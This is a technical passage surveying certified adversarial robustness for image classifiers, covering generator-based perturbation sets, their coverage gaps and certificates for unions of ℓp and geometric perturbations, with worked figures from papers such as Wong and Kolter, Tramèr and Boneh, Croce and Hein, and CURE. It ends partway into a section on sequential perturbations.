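The first property alone is too easy to satisfy. The set of all possible images contains every altered image exactly, but it is useless as a threat model, as Wong and Kolter explain in their 2020 blog post. Such a set does poorly on the second property because most of its images look nothing like x̃.

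Their main theorem links the first property to the training loss of the conditional variational autoencoder. For one pair (x, x̃), let D be the average squared ℓ2 distance between x̃ and the decoder's output, over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution. Let Kᵢ/2 bound the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's and the prior network's distributions for the i-th code value. Let r be the radius of a ball that holds a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution with as many dimensions as the code. Then some code within a distance of

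ε = B·r + √(ΣKᵢ)

of the prior's mean, measured in the prior's standard deviations, decodes to an image whose squared distance from x̃ is at most

δ = D/(1 − α).

The factor B depends on the Kᵢ, is never below 1, and approaches 1 as they shrink.

The proof has two steps:

1. The average squared error over the encoder's codes is D. If every code in the ball of radius r had an error above D/(1 − α), those codes alone would push the average above D. At least one code in the ball therefore has a smaller error.
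2. This ball is centred on the encoder's mean, while the perturbation set is centred on the prior's mean. The divergence limits how far apart the two means are, which gives the term √(ΣKᵢ), and how much wider the encoder's distribution can be, which gives B.

The theorem does not cover the set that Wong and Kolter used for CIFAR-10. With 500 code values and α = 1/2, r is about 22.3. The average divergence on the test set was 69.3, so √(ΣKᵢ) is about 11.8 and the theorem requires a radius ε of at least 34. Their set has a radius of 28. A smaller r would bring ε down to 28, but so little of the normal distribution would lie within r that the error bound would be useless. The theorem also applies only to pairs with a small loss, so it gives no guarantee for a new kind of corruption.

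A second theorem establishes the second property by bounding the average squared error over random codes from the ball. This bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with r and the Kᵢ. Wong and Kolter consider a large gap between the two bounds partly desirable, because a set whose images were on average almost identical to x̃ would contain little variation.

### How far real images are from the set

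Wong and Kolter also measured the errors directly. For each test pair, they took the encoder's code for x̃ and improved it by gradient descent within the allowed ball. They also averaged the error over random codes, and searched for the code whose image was farthest from x̃. The table gives averages over the test set. The figures in brackets are these averages converted to ℓ2 distances, assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1.

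| Learned set | Nearest image found | Random image | Farthest image found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 corruptions, 3,072 values | 0.005 (3.9) | 0.029 (9.4) | 0.17 (22.9) |
| Lighting, 70,125 values | 0.006 (20.5) | 0.049 (58.6) | 0.13 (95.5) |

The error of 0.005 is a mean squared error per value. The formulas in the paper's appendix show a plain squared distance, but the text says that the metrics are averages over all pixels, and the code in the blog post calls a function that averages. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the total squared error is therefore 0.005 × 3,072 = 15.4, and the ℓ2 distance is its square root, 3.9. Shifting every colour value by 18 steps out of 255 gives the same distance. This distance is slightly more than the largest ℓ2 radius that smoothing pixels with σ = 1 can certify from 100,000 samples (about 3.8), and far more than 36/255, or 0.14, the radius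 at which researchers usually evaluate Lipschitz networks.

The conversion is uncertain for two reasons:

- **The scale of the pixel values.** The paper does not state it. On MNIST, Wong and Kolter trained a generator to imitate an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3, where even the unaltered digit has a mean squared error of at most 0.09. The learned sets had errors of 0.25 and 0.27, so either the digits were on a wider scale than 0 to 1 or the sets fitted worse than the unaltered digit would. If the CIFAR-10 values were also rescaled, by the usual division by their standard deviation of about 0.25, the distance of 3.9 would be about 1.0.
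- **The search for the nearest image.** Images decoded from random draws of the encoder's distribution had an average error of only 0.0006, or 1.3 in ℓ2. Most of these codes should lie within the ball of radius 28, so the best code in the ball should do at least as well. The reported 0.005 is therefore probably too high. In fact, the improved codes had a slightly larger error (0.006) than the encoder's own codes (0.005), so the search did not work well.

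Under any of these readings, the distance is still several times the 0.14 radius at which Lipschitz networks are usually evaluated. A proof over the learned set therefore doesn't by itself cover the real corrupted photographs.

### Carrying a proof to real images

The proof can be extended if the classifier's score changes slowly. Let the margin be the correct class's score minus the highest other score, and let L be a bound on the margin's Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm. Suppose a verifier proves that the margin is at least M on every image in S(x). If a real image is at most a distance r from some member of S(x), its margin is at least M − L·r. The classifier is therefore correct on the real image whenever

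M > L·r.

In the two-pixel example, M is 0.05 and L is √10 ≈ 3.16, so the proof extends to every image within 0.05/3.16 = 0.016 of the segment, which excludes the misclassified image, 0.019 away.

This condition is very demanding at realistic distances. In a network whose score vector has Lipschitz constant 1, the gap between two scores can change by √2 per unit of distance. Extending a proof over a distance of 3.9 therefore requires a margin of 5.5 on every generated image, and a distance of 1.3 requires a margin of 1.9. A certificate at the usual radius of 36/255 requires a margin of only 0.2.

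Another option is to add pixel noise to the generator's output and verify over both the codes and the noise. Katz and colleagues list this as future work for their taxiing aircraft. But the noise gives the verifier one extra input per pixel, and the main reason to verify through a generator was to keep the number of inputs small.

The condition also needs a value for r. The proof is useful for images that nobody has seen yet, so r has to come from a sample. For an image the evaluator already has, any code found by search gives a valid upper bound on the distance to the set, but the evaluator could run the classifier on that image instead.

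### What a sample of real images can show

Suppose an engineer fixes the generator and the distance r, then collects 3,000 new pairs of original and altered images. A miss is an altered image farther than r from the set. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% when p exceeds 0.1%. So if there are no misses, the engineer can state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.1%. Three misses would raise the bound to about 0.26%. The bound still holds if the search for the nearest code is imperfect, because such a search can only overestimate the distance and count too many misses.

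This bound adds to the share of images without a certificate. If a classifier has a certificate with a large enough margin for 90% of images, and at most 0.1% of images are misses, then it is correct on at least 89.9%, apart from the sampling error in the 90%. Misses also accumulate over time, so a controller that processes 100 images per trip could encounter a miss on up to 10% of trips.

The 3,000 cases have to be independent. The lighting data contain 25 photographs of each scene, and the test set has only 30 scenes. If the scenes are independent and none has a miss, the 95% upper bound on the share of scenes with a miss is 9.5%, even though the test set has 750 photographs.

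Wong and Kolter did a weaker version of this test. They chose the radius of 28 on validation images, and the longest code for a corrupted test image had a length of 26.6. Since the codes for all 10,000 test photographs fell inside the ball, at most 0.03% of similar photographs should have a code outside it under any of the 12 corruptions. However, the decoded image may not be close to the real one even when the code is inside the ball. A generator trained on pairs of corrupted images, without the originals, failed the check because its radius was also 28 but its longest test code was 29.6.

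These bounds hold only for images drawn from the same source as the sample. They do not apply to an adversary, who can search for the 0.1% of images that the set leaves out or make images that the source would never produce. They also fail to apply when the source changes, so a bound from three thousand daytime photographs does not cover photographs taken at night.

A deployed system could measure each image's distance from the generator's range and switch to a fallback when that distance exceeds r. For the taxiing aircraft, the search would have only four unknowns (the position, the heading and two latent values). But a small distance would only show that the image resembles the runway seen from some position, while the proof requires it to match the aircraft's actual position. An adversary could therefore pass the check by showing the camera a realistic view from a different position.

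### Objects that generators omit

A generator's range can differ from real images by more than small pixel errors. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau and colleagues (2019) looked for whole kinds of objects that a generator leaves out. They ran a segmentation network, which labels each pixel with an object class, on real and generated images and compared the area each class covered.

One of the generators Bau and colleagues studied was a Progressive GAN, an early model for large images, trained on photographs of churches. According to MIT CSAIL's project page, it drew too few people, cars, palm trees and signboards, and too much earth, river and rock. To see what happened to the missing objects, Bau and colleagues searched for the code and internal activations that best reproduced individual real photographs. According to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*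 (2025), they found that the generators tend to omit certain objects entirely instead of drawing them badly.

A generator's omissions are dangerous for certification because each image it produces can still look convincing on its own. If a generator of street scenes omitted pedestrians, a proof over its range would cover only streets without them. Omissions can also make certification easier, since a smaller set has fewer possible counterexamples. A high certified rate may therefore be partly due to a poor generator.

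### Measuring coverage

Katz and colleagues checked coverage in their study of the taxiing aircraft. For each of their 10,000 training images, they fixed the aircraft's known position and heading, then used a verifier to find the two latent values that gave the nearest generated image. They define recall at distance r as the share of training images that have a generated image within r. This search is possible because there are only two latent values, and a verifier could not do it for a code with hundreds.

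The check showed that one of the two small networks was a bad generator. Trained directly as a GAN, it produced only views between the dashes of the centreline, and its distances were clearly larger than those of the other network, which was trained to copy a larger generator. The second network's worst match was near the limit of the sampled positions, where the angle of the runway's edge line was slightly off.

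The check used the training images, so it may overstate how well the generator covers new ones. All the images came from a flight simulator and showed one 200-metre stretch of runway. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. The proof relies on a chain of approximations: the simulator stands in for the runway, a convolutional generator for the simulator, and a smaller network for that generator. Cai and colleagues add that the original camera images were 200×360 pixels in colour, while the proof uses 8×16 pixels in greyscale. The reduction loses nothing for a controller that takes such small images, but the proof gives little evidence about controllers that use the full picture.

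For larger generators, researchers estimate coverage from samples, using a pretrained network to turn real and generated images into feature vectors. To compute recall, they draw a ball around each generated image that extends to its k-th nearest generated neighbour, then measure the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball. For the coverage metric, they draw the balls around real images instead and measure the share of balls that contain a generated image.

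*Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) reports both measures for generators trained on ImageNet:

| Generator | Type | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | Diffusion | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| LDM | Diffusion | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| BigGAN | GAN | 0.44 | 0.57 |

Measured by recall, diffusion models cover real images much better than the older BigGAN and slightly better than the best GAN, but they still miss about a fifth to a quarter of real images. These figures depend heavily on how recall is computed. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026), for example, gives recalls of 0.53 for StyleGAN-XL, and 0.57 and 0.59 for two diffusion-type models, DiT-XL/2 and SiT-XL/2.

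FID, the usual quality score for generators, is a poor measure of coverage. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a generator can get a good FID with a handful of sharp, nearly identical images. *CADMA* (2026) argues that recall and similar measures can overestimate coverage. For example, if one generated image lies among ten similar real ones, all ten may count as covered. *CADMA* instead matches real and generated samples within small neighbourhoods, so a region with too few generated images lowers the score.

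A proof over all allowed codes covers every image those codes produce, however rare, whereas these measures depend on which images appear in a finite sample. A real image can have a code so improbable that the image is absent from a sample of 50,000, and recall would then count it as missing. A real image can also be close to a generated one in feature space but far away in pixels. Recall therefore cannot supply the distance r for the margin argument, although low recall is a good reason to look for missing content.

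The range of a diffusion model with deterministic sampling could in principle contain almost every image, including meaningless ones, if the codes were unlimited. The perturbation set that a certificate covers therefore depends on which codes the user allows. High recall for random codes does not show that a small ball of codes around one photograph contains a code for its snowy version.

### Images whose true label has changed

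A set can also contain too much, including images of another class, which a certified classifier must misclassify.

Training a variational autoencoder does not prevent a few codes from decoding to something very different, because it controls an average error, which can be small even when this happens. Wong and Kolter illustrate the problem with a function that is zero except for a narrow spike. If the spike is 10 high and its base 0.02 wide, the average under a standard normal distribution is below 0.1, but the maximum is 10. If the spike gets taller and its width shrinks faster than its height grows, the average goes to zero while the maximum grows without limit.

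In their CIFAR-10 set, the farthest image the search found had an average error of 0.17, 34 times that of the nearest one. A large distance is not necessarily a fault, because a rotated digit is also far from the original in pixels. People therefore have to look at the images, especially the worst ones, because random codes rarely produce them. In the lighting set, the adversarial images at full radius included the shadows that hid objects.

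Katz and colleagues removed part of their latent space for a related reason. Their generator often produced artefacts when a latent value was near the edge of the range −1 to 1, so they kept only values between −0.8 and 0.8, which removed 36% of the square latent space. They report that this restriction did not significantly worsen the distances to the training images.

As with norm balls, a larger latent ball covers more real changes but admits more artefacts and label changes. Wong and Kolter's preference for a set that is too large is sensible for training and testing with attacks, but it makes certification harder, because one unrecognisable image in the set is enough to block the certificate for an otherwise robust classifier.

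### Who checks the specification?

One defence of certifying over a generator's outputs is that every formal specification is a model of what people want, and people have to check it. A norm ball is also such a model, and it matches human judgement poorly. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to mathematically describe every image a real controller might encounter, so a proof over the outputs of a good generator may be the best one available.

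Wu and colleagues accept that their guarantee is only as good as the generator, but argue that verification helps improve the generator because people can inspect the counterexamples. Inspection can reveal images that the set should not contain, but not images that it omits, because an image outside the generator's range can never appear as a counterexample. If the generator leaves out snow, a network that fails on snow can still pass verification. Finding such omissions takes new real images and a distance measurement like that of Katz and colleagues.

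The same issue arises in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a much more ambitious proposal by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues. It would base safety guarantees for AI systems on three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a specification of acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the taxiing study, a generator serves as the world model. The paper ranks ways of building world models by how much assurance they give. A learned black-box simulator, which is essentially what an image generator is, ranks near the bottom, below models that human experts have fully audited.

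Andrew Dickson argued in his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. In his view, the most serious threats involve systems, such as human biology, that nobody can model or measure precisely enough for a strong guarantee. The objection has less force for a narrow task, where an engineer can, for example, photograph a runway thousands of times and measure how closely the generator can reproduce each picture. Nobody can collect a comparable sample of every effect that a general AI system might have on the world.

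## Certificates for the union of several perturbation types

A certificate for one type of perturbation does not cover the others. A defender who expects several types can define a perturbation set for each and require the classifier to withstand the union of these sets. For each image, the adversary picks one type and submits one altered image of that type. Perceptual adversarial training also aims to cover many types, but it uses a single large set and gives no certificate.

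A certificate for a union of perturbation sets consists of one certificate per set, all for the same image and classifier. Certified union accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and the method certifies for every set.

### What single-type results imply

Suppose a classifier has a certified accuracy of 60% for one perturbation type and 50% for another. Out of ten images, six have the first certificate and five have the second. The union accuracy, which is the share of images with both certificates, can be as high as 50%, if all five are among the six. It can be as low as 10%, because eleven certificates spread over ten images leave at least one image with both. With n types, the union accuracy is at most the lowest single accuracy and at least the sum of the single accuracies minus (n − 1) × 100%.

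Clean accuracy narrows this range because certified accuracy counts only correctly classified images. If the classifier gets eight of the ten images right, all eleven certificates belong to those eight, so at least three images have both certificates. This raises the lower limit from 10% to 30%.

Measured union accuracies are often close to the upper limit. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, observed that on most images their networks withstood either every type of attack or none. But the upper limit is low if the classifier is weak against even one type.

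Tramèr and Boneh point out that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to a different perturbation type, may be robust to neither type. An attack of either type fools the member that is robust only to the other, and that member's error can decide the ensemble's output.

### Why one type of robustness can exclude another

Tramèr and Boneh use an artificial task to show that robustness to one perturbation type can conflict with robustness to another. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label with a probability of, for example, 95%. There are also 10,000 weak features, each normally distributed with mean 0.02 times the label and standard deviation 1.

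The table shows the accuracy of two simple rules against an attacker who may make either an ℓ∞ change of 0.04 or an ℓ1 change of 2.

| Rule | No attack | ℓ∞ change of 0.04 | ℓ1 change of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0–5% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The ℓ1 attacker can use its whole budget to change the strong feature from +1 to −1, but the same budget moves the sum of the weak features, which is typically around 200 in size, by only 2. The ℓ∞ attacker barely changes the strong feature but shifts all 10,000 weak features at once, which moves their sum by 400.

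Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier on this data has an average error of at least 50% over the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, which is the error it would get by always giving the same answer. If the strong feature points to +1 and the weak features lean towards −1, the input could be a positive example after an ℓ∞ attack or a negative example after an ℓ1 attack. The two attacks produce exactly the same distribution of inputs, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. They prove a similar, slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ noise paired with small rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones.

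Tramèr and Boneh note that such distributions are much simpler than real data. On CIFAR-10, the conflict was milder. Networks trained and tested on a single attack type had 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255 and 66.2% under ℓ1 attacks of 2000/255 (about 7.8). Without any conflict, one network could have reached a union accuracy of 66.2%, but the best network trained on both types reached 61.1%.

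### Training against several attacks

Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of extending adversarial training to several perturbation types. The "max" strategy runs an attack of each type on every training image and trains on the adversarial example with the highest loss. The "avg" strategy trains on all of them.

Both did badly on MNIST against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. The networks learned to ignore pixel changes below a threshold, which stops ℓ∞ attacks but also removes the gradient that ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks follow. These attacks failed even though adversarial examples existed, and gradient-free attacks reduced the union accuracy to about 50%. A certificate would not have overestimated robustness in this way.

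Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merged the separate attacks into one. At each step, their attack tries the best step for each of the three norms and keeps the one that raises the loss most. Training against it gave 47.0% union accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, at radii of 0.03 (ℓ∞), 0.5 (ℓ2) and 12 (ℓ1), compared with 40.6% for the best simple combination of attacks. On MNIST, the figures were 58.4% and 42.1%.

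### Two certificates that imply a third

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, showed that certificates for an ℓ1 ball and an ℓ∞ ball can together cover much more than the two balls. Their argument relies on a ReLU network being affine (linear plus a constant) in the region around an input where no unit switches on or off.

Suppose that an ℓ1 ball of radius 1 and an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 around an image both lie in this region, and that the network classifies every point in both correctly. Because the region is convex, it also contains the convex hull of the two balls, which consists of all weighted averages of their points. The right class's lead over any other class is an affine function in the region, and an affine function that is positive at two points is positive at every weighted average of them. The network's answer is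 therefore correct on the whole hull.

To see what this adds, consider the largest ℓ2 ball that each set contains. A change that leaves both balls must alter some pixel by more than 0.1 and have a total size above 1. The shortest such change in ℓ2 alters one pixel by 0.1 and spreads the remaining 0.9 evenly over all the others. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, its length is

√(0.1² + 0.9²/783) ≈ 0.105,

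so the union alone guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only about 0.1.

For the hull, let the lead at the image be 1 and let w be its gradient. Each certificate limits w:

- The worst ℓ1 change spends its whole budget of 1 on the pixel with the largest gradient entry. The lead survives this, so no entry of w is larger than 1 in absolute value.
- The worst ℓ∞ change moves every pixel by 0.1. The lead survives this too, so the absolute values of the entries add up to at most 10.

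The sum of the squared entries is at most the largest entry times the sum of the entries, which is 1 × 10 = 10. The ℓ2 length of w is therefore at most √10, so a change must have an ℓ2 length of at least 1/√10 ≈ 0.316 to remove the lead. This bound is exact, because if w has ten entries equal to 1 and the rest are zero, changing those ten pixels by 0.1 each removes the lead.

Croce and Hein's theorem gives the radius of the largest ℓp ball in the hull for any p above 1. With ℓ1 radius ε₁ and ℓ∞ radius ε∞, it is

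ε₁ / (ε₁/ε∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q),

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞ and 1/p + 1/q = 1. In the example, ε₁/ε∞ is 10, α is 0 and q is 2, which again gives 1/√10 ≈ 0.3162. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula. The corresponding radius for the union shrinks towards ε∞ as images get larger.

The result depends on the network being affine. Changing one pixel by 0.15 and ninety others by 0.01 gives an ℓ2 norm of only 0.18, but the change lies outside both balls. A network that is not affine in the region between the balls could misclassify this image even though both certificates are correct.

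### Certified results from widening the linear regions

Croce and Hein train networks to have large linear regions. Their penalty, MMR-Universal, increases the loss when a training image's ℓ1 or ℓ∞ distances to the nearest points where a unit switches, or to the decision boundaries, fall below a target. After training, existing verifiers check the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls separately.

The table shows the results in percent. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. The union accuracies come from the first 1,000 test images of each dataset.

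| Dataset | Radii (ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞) | Clean | Union under attack | Union certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 97.0 | 87.6 | 79.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 81.4 | 56.5 | 47.1 |
| German traffic signs | 3, 0.2, 4/255 | 84.0 | 48.4 | 47.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2, 0.1, 2/255 | 53.0 | 36.2 | 35.4 |

Ten other ways of training the same kind of network gave certified union accuracies of at most 2.0% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on MNIST, although many of these networks held up under attack. One MNIST network with certified training for ℓ∞ withstood all attacks on 95.2% of images, but the verifiers could not prove union robustness for any image. On CIFAR-10, the most resistant of the ten had 49.2% union accuracy under attack, 13 percentage points more than the MMR-Universal network. The MMR-Universal penalty thus made the network easier to verify but more vulnerable to attack.

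In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, Croce and Hein (2021) tested a form of adversarial training, also based on the hull, that takes less compute. At the radii common in attack studies on CIFAR-10, 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 12 for ℓ1, the largest ℓ2 ball inside the hull has radius 0.61, compared with 0.22 for the union. The usual ℓ2 radius is 0.5, so an affine classifier that withstands the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks also withstands the ℓ2 attack. Croce and Hein conjectured that this holds approximately for neural networks and trained without ℓ2 attacks.

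Three epochs of this training raised an ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy under union attack from 7.7% to 42.2%. Training with the attack of Maini and colleagues for the same number of epochs reached 42.6% but took nearly twice as long. Starting from a much larger network, Croce and Hein reached more than 51%. None of these accuracies is certified, and Croce and Hein write that the provable method works only for small networks and relatively small radii.

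### Exact union certificates for prototype classifiers

The ℓ2 prototype classifiers of Voráček and Hein get multi-norm certificates without any special training, because the earlier formula for the distance to the hyperplane between two prototypes extends to other norms. Only the denominator changes. If d⁺ and d⁻ are again the ℓ2 distances to the right-class and wrong-class prototypes, and v is the difference between the two prototypes, the radius is

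((d⁻)² − (d⁺)²)/(2‖v‖),

where ‖v‖ is the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 radius, the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ radius, and the ℓ∞ norm for an ℓ1 radius.

In the earlier example, the distances were 0.30 and 0.80 and the prototypes were 0.60 apart. Suppose the prototypes differ by 0.36 in one pixel and 0.48 in another. The numerator is 0.55, so the radii are 0.55/1.20 = 0.46 for ℓ2, 0.55/1.68 = 0.33 for ℓ∞ and 0.55/0.96 = 0.57 for ℓ1.

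When there are many prototypes, Voráček and Hein compute the exact distance to the nearest counterexample by solving small linear programs for ℓ1 and ℓ∞, and quadratic programs for ℓ2. This takes 0.5 to 1.3 seconds per image and norm on MNIST. They use the same MNIST radii as Croce and Hein. The table shows certified accuracy in percent.

| Classifier | Clean | ℓ1 = 1 | ℓ2 = 0.3 | ℓ∞ = 0.1 | Union |
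|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained ℓ2 prototypes | 97.3 | 96.2 | 95.6 | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| All training images as prototypes | 96.9 | 95.0 | 93.6 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| MMR-Universal network | 97.0 | 79.2 | 89.6 | 87.6 | 79.2 |

The prototype classifier's 85.8% is exact, while the network's true union accuracy lies between its certified 79.2% and its 87.6% accuracy under attack. The prototype classifier therefore has the better guarantee but is not necessarily more robust. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which requires no training, comes within a percentage point of the network's certified union accuracy.

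The hull argument also applies here. If a single correct-class prototype certifies both the ℓ1 and the ℓ∞ ball, both balls lie on the correct side of every relevant hyperplane, and so does their convex hull. At these radii, the hull contains an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.316, so the ℓ2 certificate at 0.3 follows. However, pixel-space prototypes do not work well on photographs, so these results do not extend to CIFAR-10.

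### Training larger networks for several certificates

Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, train standard convolutional networks for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ certificates together. They describe their framework, CURE, as the first deterministic one for multi-norm certified training. The earlier MMR-Universal was also deterministic, but its networks were small.

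CURE builds on a single-norm training method by Mark Niklas Müller and colleagues. For each image, that method finds an adversarial example inside the ball, draws a small box around it, and computes the interval loss on that box. After training, the verifier α,β-CROWN computes the certificates for the network.

There are three simple ways to combine the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ losses:

- **Joint** takes a weighted sum of the two.
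- **Max** uses the larger one for each image.
- **Random** computes the ℓ∞ loss on one half of each batch and the ℓ2 loss on the other, which saves about half of the bound computations.

Jiang and colleagues split the union error into the error under the harder type and the share of images that withstand the harder type but fail under the easier one. In the example with certified accuracies of 60% and 50%, the first part is 50% and the second lies between 0% and 40%. Training can reduce the second part by making the same images certifiable under both types.

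For each norm, interval propagation gives an upper limit on how far each class's score can exceed the correct class's score. CURE converts these limits into a probability distribution over the classes and penalizes differences between the distributions for the two norms, a method called **bound alignment**. For an image of a cat, the penalty is high if "dog" has the highest limit under ℓ∞ but "deer" has the highest under ℓ2. The penalty applies only to images that interval bounds already certify for one of the norms, so training concentrates on images that could get both certificates.

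CURE also mixes ordinary training into certified training. It runs one epoch of each from the same weights, compares the two updates layer by layer, and keeps the ordinary update only in layers where the two point in similar directions. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radii, bound alignment raised the certified union accuracy of Max from 16.8% to 23.6%, and adding the mixing step raised it to 26.3%.

The full method trains a network from scratch, while a shorter variant uses bound alignment to fine-tune an ℓ∞-trained network. The table shows certified accuracy, in percent, over the union of ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls. TinyImageNet is a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet.

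| Images and radii (ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1) | ℓ∞ training only | Best of Joint, Max, Random | CURE from scratch | CURE fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 94.9 | 97.2 | 97.5 | 96.5 |
| MNIST: 0.3, 1, 2 | 38.5 | 50.3 | 70.5 | 63.2 |
| CIFAR-10: 2/255, 0.25, 0.5 | 60.3 | 60.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| CIFAR-10: 8/255, 0.5, 1 | 3.5 | 24.0 | 26.3 | 29.3 |
| CIFAR-100: 2/255, 0.25, 0.5 | 14.8 | 27.0 | 30.4 | not reported |
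| TinyImageNet: 1/255, 36/255, 72/255 | 12.9 | 23.5 | 22.4 | 16.6 |

The largest gains over ℓ∞ training are 32.0 points on MNIST, 25.8 on CIFAR-10 and 10.6 on TinyImageNet. The paper's abstract is worded as if these gains were accuracies.

On CIFAR-10, CURE's advantage over ℓ∞ training alone depends on the radii. At the smaller radii, every image certified for ℓ∞ was also certified for ℓ2 and ℓ1, so ℓ∞ training came within a percentage point of CURE's union accuracy. At the larger radii, the ℓ∞ network's certified accuracy was 36.3% for ℓ∞ but only 6.0% for ℓ2 and 3.8% for ℓ1. Fine-tuning gave the best union accuracy but lowered clean accuracy from 51.8% to 40.2%. Training from scratch lowered it only to 49.5%.

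The TinyImageNet figures come from 170 test images, so the difference between 23.5% and 22.4% is two images. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the verifier checked 1,000 images.

On MNIST, CURE certifies 97.5% of images, compared with 85.8% for prototypes and 79.2% for MMR-Universal, both earlier methods. It does so at the same ℓ1 and ℓ∞ radii as Croce and Hein (1 and 0.1) and at a larger ℓ2 radius. The CIFAR-10 results of CURE and MMR-Universal are harder to compare because CURE uses a larger ℓ2 radius but a smaller ℓ1 radius.

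A single ℓ2 certificate can also cover a union if its radius is large enough. An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 contains the ℓ1 ball of radius 0.5, and on CIFAR-10 it also contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255, whose corners are 0.43 from the centre in ℓ2 distance. Jiang and colleagues list a 2023 Lipschitz network, trained without multi-norm training, with a certified accuracy of 52.2% at this ℓ2 radius. Its certified union accuracy is therefore at least 52.2% at the smaller CIFAR-10 radii, only nine points below CURE. This approach doesn't work at the larger radii, where the ℓ2 ball would need a radius of 1.74.

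CURE does not train on ℓ1 perturbations because, according to Jiang and colleagues, ℓ1 verification is slower and gives looser bounds. Its ℓ2 training propagates boxes instead of balls, which loses precision.

### Unions that include other kinds of change

These certified unions contain only norm balls. Jiang and colleagues also certify their networks against rotations, other geometric changes, and attacks that replace a 2×2 square of pixels, but they report each separately.

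Their figures still give bounds on certified accuracy for a wider union, provided they refer to the same test images. On MNIST at the larger radii, CURE from scratch has a clean accuracy of 98.0% and certified accuracies of 70.5% for the three norms together and 77.4% for 2×2 patches. Certified images are all correctly classified, so at least 70.5 + 77.4 − 98.0 = 49.9% of the test images must be certified for both, and the certified accuracy for norms and patches together is between 49.9% and 70.5%. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radii, the same network type has a clean accuracy of 49.5% and certified accuracies of 26.3% for the norms and 34.2% for rotations of up to 10°, so the certified accuracy for norms and rotations together is between 11.0% and 26.3%.

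Multi-norm training helped somewhat with geometric changes, which it had not covered. On CIFAR-10, the average certified accuracy over three sets of these changes was 28.1% with ℓ∞ training and 34.9% with the Joint loss. Training for certified robustness to geometric changes did not help similarly with the three norms. At the smaller radii, networks trained this way reached a certified union accuracy of at most 21.5%, compared with 61.2% for CURE.

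A certificate for the union of noise and rotations would not cover images with a little of both. Tramèr and Boneh tested an adversary who splits the budget between two perturbation types, for example by using half the allowed noise after half the allowed rotation. For two norm balls, these mixtures form exactly the convex hull of the union, so a linear classifier that is robust to the union is also robust to the mixtures. Neural networks were nearly as robust to the mixtures as to the union. On CIFAR-10, mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy under attack only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

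This argument does not cover rotations, because a half-rotated image is not the average of the original and the fully rotated one. Mixing ℓ∞ noise with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. The set of possible perturbations is even larger if an adversary can apply both changes at full strength, one after the other.

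## Certificates for several perturbations applied in sequence

A photograph can be tilted, too bright and noisy at the same time, and a certificate for the union of these perturbation types does not cover such an image.

Take an image with two pixels, 0.2 and 0.8. An adversary who adds the same amount to both keeps them 0.6 apart, unless a value is clipped at 0 or 1. An adversary who multiplies both by the same factor keeps the second four times the first. Halving both values and then adding 0.3 gives (0.4, 0.7). These pixels are 0.3 apart and the second is 1.75 times the first, so neither adversary alone can produce this image.

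In pixel space, varying the strength of one perturbation traces a curve, while varying the strengths of two applied in sequence traces a surface. This surface contains both individual curves because either strength can be zero. A certificate for the sequence therefore implies one for the union of the two curves, but the converse does not hold.

The order of the changes also matters, and six changes have 720 possible orders. Halving the pixel values (0.2, 0.8) and then adding 0.3 gives (0.4, 0.7). Adding 0.3 first gives (0.5, 1.1), which an image file stores as (0.5, 1), and halving then gives (0.25, 0.5).

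### Attacks that choose the order

*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that applies up to six changes in sequence: hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation and ℓ∞ noise. Projected gradient descent searches each change's allowed range for the most damaging strength.

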